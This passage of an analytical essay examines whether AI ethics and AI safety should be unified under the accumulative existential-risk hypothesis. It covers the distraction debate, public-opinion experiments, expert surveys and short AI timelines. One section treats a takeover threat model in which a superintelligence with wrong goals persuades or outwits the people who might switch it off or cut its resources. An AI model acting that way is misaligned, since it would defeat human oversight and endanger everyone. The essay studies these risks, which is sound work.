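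Research habits help keep the fields apart. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and found that those with a technical focus tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so researchers elsewhere may be even less open to such work. This matters for the accumulative argument because premises 2 and 3 are largely about people, and no test of a model alone can show whether hospital staff could still do their jobs without it. Bo and colleagues point to an earlier mistake of this kind, in which engineers developed tools to explain AI decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use AI well. Experiments later showed that explanations could make people rely on AI too much.

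Roytburg and Miller write that some engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to act on, because they can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model. Ethics researchers, they write, complain that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harm

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Many critics have made the same complaint, but usually in interviews and opinion pieces that leave the reasoning implicit. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as an argument with two premises. According to one, talk of existential risk has four effects:

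- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harm. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic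 risk from the largest models.

The seven researchers conclude that the charge of distraction is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a team with limited time has to choose. Their examples show that the charge lacks good evidence, but there are too few examples to show that it is false. Most are American and from 2023 or 2024. One of the researchers also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

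The evidence on public opinion is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read either five news headlines with short introductions or no headlines. The headlines covered AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

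As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Whichever headlines people saw, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

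These experiments tested public concern, but most of the dispute is about money and laws. People can worry about both bias and extinction, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that ethics organisations still receive funding, but this doesn't show how much they would have received otherwise. A better test would compare foundations that started programmes on existential risk with similar ones that didn't, and see whether their grants for work on discrimination changed.

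Warning of extinction may not even be an effective way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A single catastrophic event may still be easier to imagine and communicate than harm that builds up through everyday use, as Li and colleagues suggest. Donors and ministers might respond differently from the public, so the test doesn't settle the dispute about funding.

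If the accumulative hypothesis is true, the distraction dispute matters to AI safety too. Moving money from fighting surveillance to preventing an AI takeover would reduce one existential risk while allowing another to grow.

### What Kasirzadeh claims

Kasirzadeh calls the strict separation of social and existential risks "epistemically unsound", meaning that it misrepresents how they are related. The paper recommends giving "equal attention" to how social harms might compound and to how a superintelligent system might fail. It also suggests that the two fields exchange methods. For example, researchers first tried to make models understandable partly to expose social harms, and safety researchers now use related techniques to look for dangerous behaviour. Kasirzadeh warns that separate groups assessing bias, catastrophe and extinction could miss a danger that develops between their subjects.

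The claim that the two kinds of risk can be causally related is modest and believable, since a small harm can contribute to something much worse. But the distinction between them can still be sound. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet doctors have good reasons to distinguish the habit from the disease, and many who treat the cancer know little about tobacco taxes. Similarly, a specialist in hiring software and a specialist in AI agents could both accept Kasirzadeh's argument and carry on with their work unchanged.

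Equal attention to AI safety and AI ethics is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. But even if both were equally likely, the better use of the next research grant would depend on what it could achieve in each field. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, so the argument doesn't make every subject in AI ethics equally important.

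Experts' views of AI risks don't follow the boundary between the fields. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their ratings. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive races, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. AI ethics researchers have written extensively about the last two. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 risks if organisations carry on as usual. With practical safeguards, they still put it above 10% for five, including inequality and unemployment.

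This is a good reason to take social harms seriously, but weak support for the accumulative hypothesis. The study counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. A million deaths would be an immense tragedy, but that is about one in every 8,000 people alive. The percentages are averages of the experts' opinions. The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers don't show whether false information makes unemployment more dangerous, or whether either makes society less able to survive a shock.

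### Objections from AI ethics

A family that lost its home in the Dutch benefits scandal has a claim on the state whether or not its suffering brought civilisation closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny this. But defending research on injustice as a way to prevent catastrophe makes funding for that research depend on an unproven chain of causes. If researchers later found that bias doesn't weaken society's resilience, a funder who had supported the work for that reason would have reason to stop, even though the bias would be just as unjust.

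The hypothesis could also lead people to rank some victims above others. A harm contributes most to collapse if it affects huge numbers of people or damages something that everyone needs, such as the power grid or the banks. Discrimination often falls on a small group with little power, and society can run smoothly while treating that group terribly. In the MISTER scenario, rights infringement has no separate effect after the blackout.

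Some of the literature already focuses on harms that could affect most of the population, which is a reasonable choice. Grey and Segerie leave discrimination off their list of five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in, and growing human dependence on AI. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's argument to bring the loss of shared prosperity into AI safety, on the grounds that it could polarise and destabilise society.

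A ranking by resilience could even favour an injustice. If a government monitors a minority so closely that its members can't organise protests, someone who measures resilience by public order might record an improvement. Murray and colleagues' interviews suggest that this would be a mistake, because people who are afraid to organise can't help correct what their government does wrong. But people shouldn't have to prove that the surveillance makes a collapse more likely before they object to it.

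Preventing collapse is an extra reason to fight injustice and doesn't weaken the original one, but it can change which projects get funded. If two projects prevent equally grave injustices and only one also makes society more resilient, a funder who cares about both justice and resilience will choose that one.

The problem is much worse for someone who gives great weight to future generations. Suppose a funder must choose between a project that would prevent 1,000 false accusations of fraud and one that would lower existential risk by one in a billion. If the funder counts only the eight billion people alive today, lowering the risk saves eight lives on average, and the funder could reasonably prefer to prevent the accusations. If the funder also counts a quadrillion possible future people, lowering the risk saves a million lives on average, and the funder would certainly choose that instead.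 An ethics researcher who welcomes the accumulative argument as a new source of support should therefore ask how much weight the supporter gives to future people.

### A link too weak to guide priorities

AI safety researchers might object that the link between social harms and existential risk is too uncertain to change what they do. There is little evidence for premise 2, and humanity would probably recover even from an extreme collapse, which counts against premise 5. Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios underestimate public resistance further weakens the case for the link.

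In the earlier illustration, social harms from AI raised existential risk from 0.01% to 0.1%, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. Suppose removing a tenth of those harms removes a tenth of the added risk, or 0.009 points. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Safety research that lowered this chance by only one part in a hundred would remove 0.03 points, more than three times as much.

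But the comparison depends on a number that nobody has measured. If social harms raised existential risk to 1% instead of 0.1%, removing a tenth of them would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and the ranking would reverse. The effort required matters too, since removing a tenth of all social harm from AI would be an enormous undertaking. The argument can't show that social harms deserve priority, but safety researchers also lack the evidence to dismiss them altogether.

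### If powerful AI arrives within a few years

Timing is another problem, because Kasirzadeh set the MISTER scenario in 2040 and many forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human experts well before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence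 explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

If the earliest of these forecasts is right, slow decline has little time to cause a catastrophe. In Model B, the toy model in which repair weakens along with society, resilience fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 in the first three years after harm increased, and took more than 40 years to reach zero. The model's numbers are invented, but a decline that takes decades could hardly be the main danger in a world that AI might transform by 2030.

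Forecasts like these also weaken the case for attending only to present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that after 60 years of warnings, none of the conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe had appeared, including AI that improves itself. It concluded that governments should deal with demonstrable harms such as bias and job losses. A year later, the AI Futures Project based its shorter forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This isn't yet AI redesigning itself without people, but it is no longer fair to say there is no sign of self-improvement.

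There are several ways to defend the accumulative hypothesis against short timelines. Erdil's median date leaves as much time as the MISTER scenario does. Harm may also accumulate faster as AI becomes more capable, and the process was already under way in 2026, since trust in many institutions had been falling for years. More importantly, the condition of society when very capable AI arrives could also affect the decisive risk.

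### Weak institutions and a sudden takeover

Some critics of existential risk arguments say that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the chances after it is built would help much, because it could probably persuade or outwit the people in charge. If they are right, the decisions that companies and governments make beforehand matter most. Those decisions are better if regulators are competent, employees can report dangers without losing their jobs, and journalists can find out what laboratories are doing.

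A simple formula shows how this could matter:

decisive risk = *d* × *f*

Here *d* is the chance that somebody builds a system that has the wrong goals and could take over, and *f* is the chance that people fail to stop it. If *d* is 10% and weakened institutions raise *f* from 20% to 30%, the decisive risk rises from 2% to 3%. Better institutions might also reduce *d* by preventing companies from building such a system. None of these effects takes decades, so short timelines make them more urgent to address.

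The reply gives AI safety researchers a good reason to care about institutions. But the reason is that, on this view, weak institutions are an existential risk factor, and the reply no longer relies on the five premises.

The argument also supports only some of the work in AI ethics. A regulator captured by the companies it oversees clearly matters to the decisive risk, but unfair hiring software in a supermarket has a much weaker connection to it. Repair can be slow. The Dutch government was still compensating families more than five years after the cabinet resigned. Anyone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 might therefore sensibly focus on a few institutions, such as the agencies that test advanced models, and leave wider repairs for later.

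Better institutions would still need research on takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of the opposing view, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness and poor oversight, so people should work on those instead of on superintelligence. They answer that nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying how a takeover might happen. An honest, well-funded and trusted regulator could still approve a dangerous system because nobody had worked out how to test it.

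### What the fields could share

Kasirzadeh's argument could lead people in AI safety and AI ethics to agree about causes while still disagreeing about priorities, or to support the same law for different reasons.

AI safety and AI ethics could both accept, as a serious hypothesis, that some social harms raise existential risk. The argument supports taking this hypothesis seriously but doesn't establish it, because nobody has measured how far harms from AI reinforce one another or reduce society's resilience. Agreeing on it would also change little in practice, because the two fields could still work separately, as a heart surgeon and an expert on tobacco taxes can while agreeing that smoking is dangerous.

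The argument is most useful as a source of research problems that safety and ethics researchers can share. Testing premises 2 and 3 would require following many AI systems and their users over several years. This would need safety researchers' knowledge of how AI systems fail and interact, and ethics researchers' experience with the people those failures affect. Few papers study the combined safety of many systems, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

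Other shared problems don't depend on the hypothesis. Even if society is in no danger of collapse, a company needs to know whether its safeguards conflict, because a safeguard against one kind of harm may cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can make models biased against marginalised groups, and they recommend studying such conflicts systematically. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

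The two fields can support the same policies without agreeing on causes or values. Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears another benefits scandal can both support independent audits, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 discuss public oversight of this kind, but only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers does. The argument adds one policy, monitoring the combined effect of many systems, that neither field would be likely to reach alone. It doesn't settle whether to limit access to powerful models, where a safety researcher may worry about misuse and an ethics researcher about the power of the few companies that would keep access.

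The argument can't resolve differences in values between AI safety and AI ethics. Its conclusion is about causes, and facts about causes can't settle how much weight to give a family wronged today against people who might live in a thousand years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set such differences aside and concentrate on shared problems. They also suggest that researchers need better ways to tell disputes about evidence from disputes about values. A measurement of lost resilience could help with the evidence, but two people who accepted it could still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on helping wronged families or on preventing an AI takeover.
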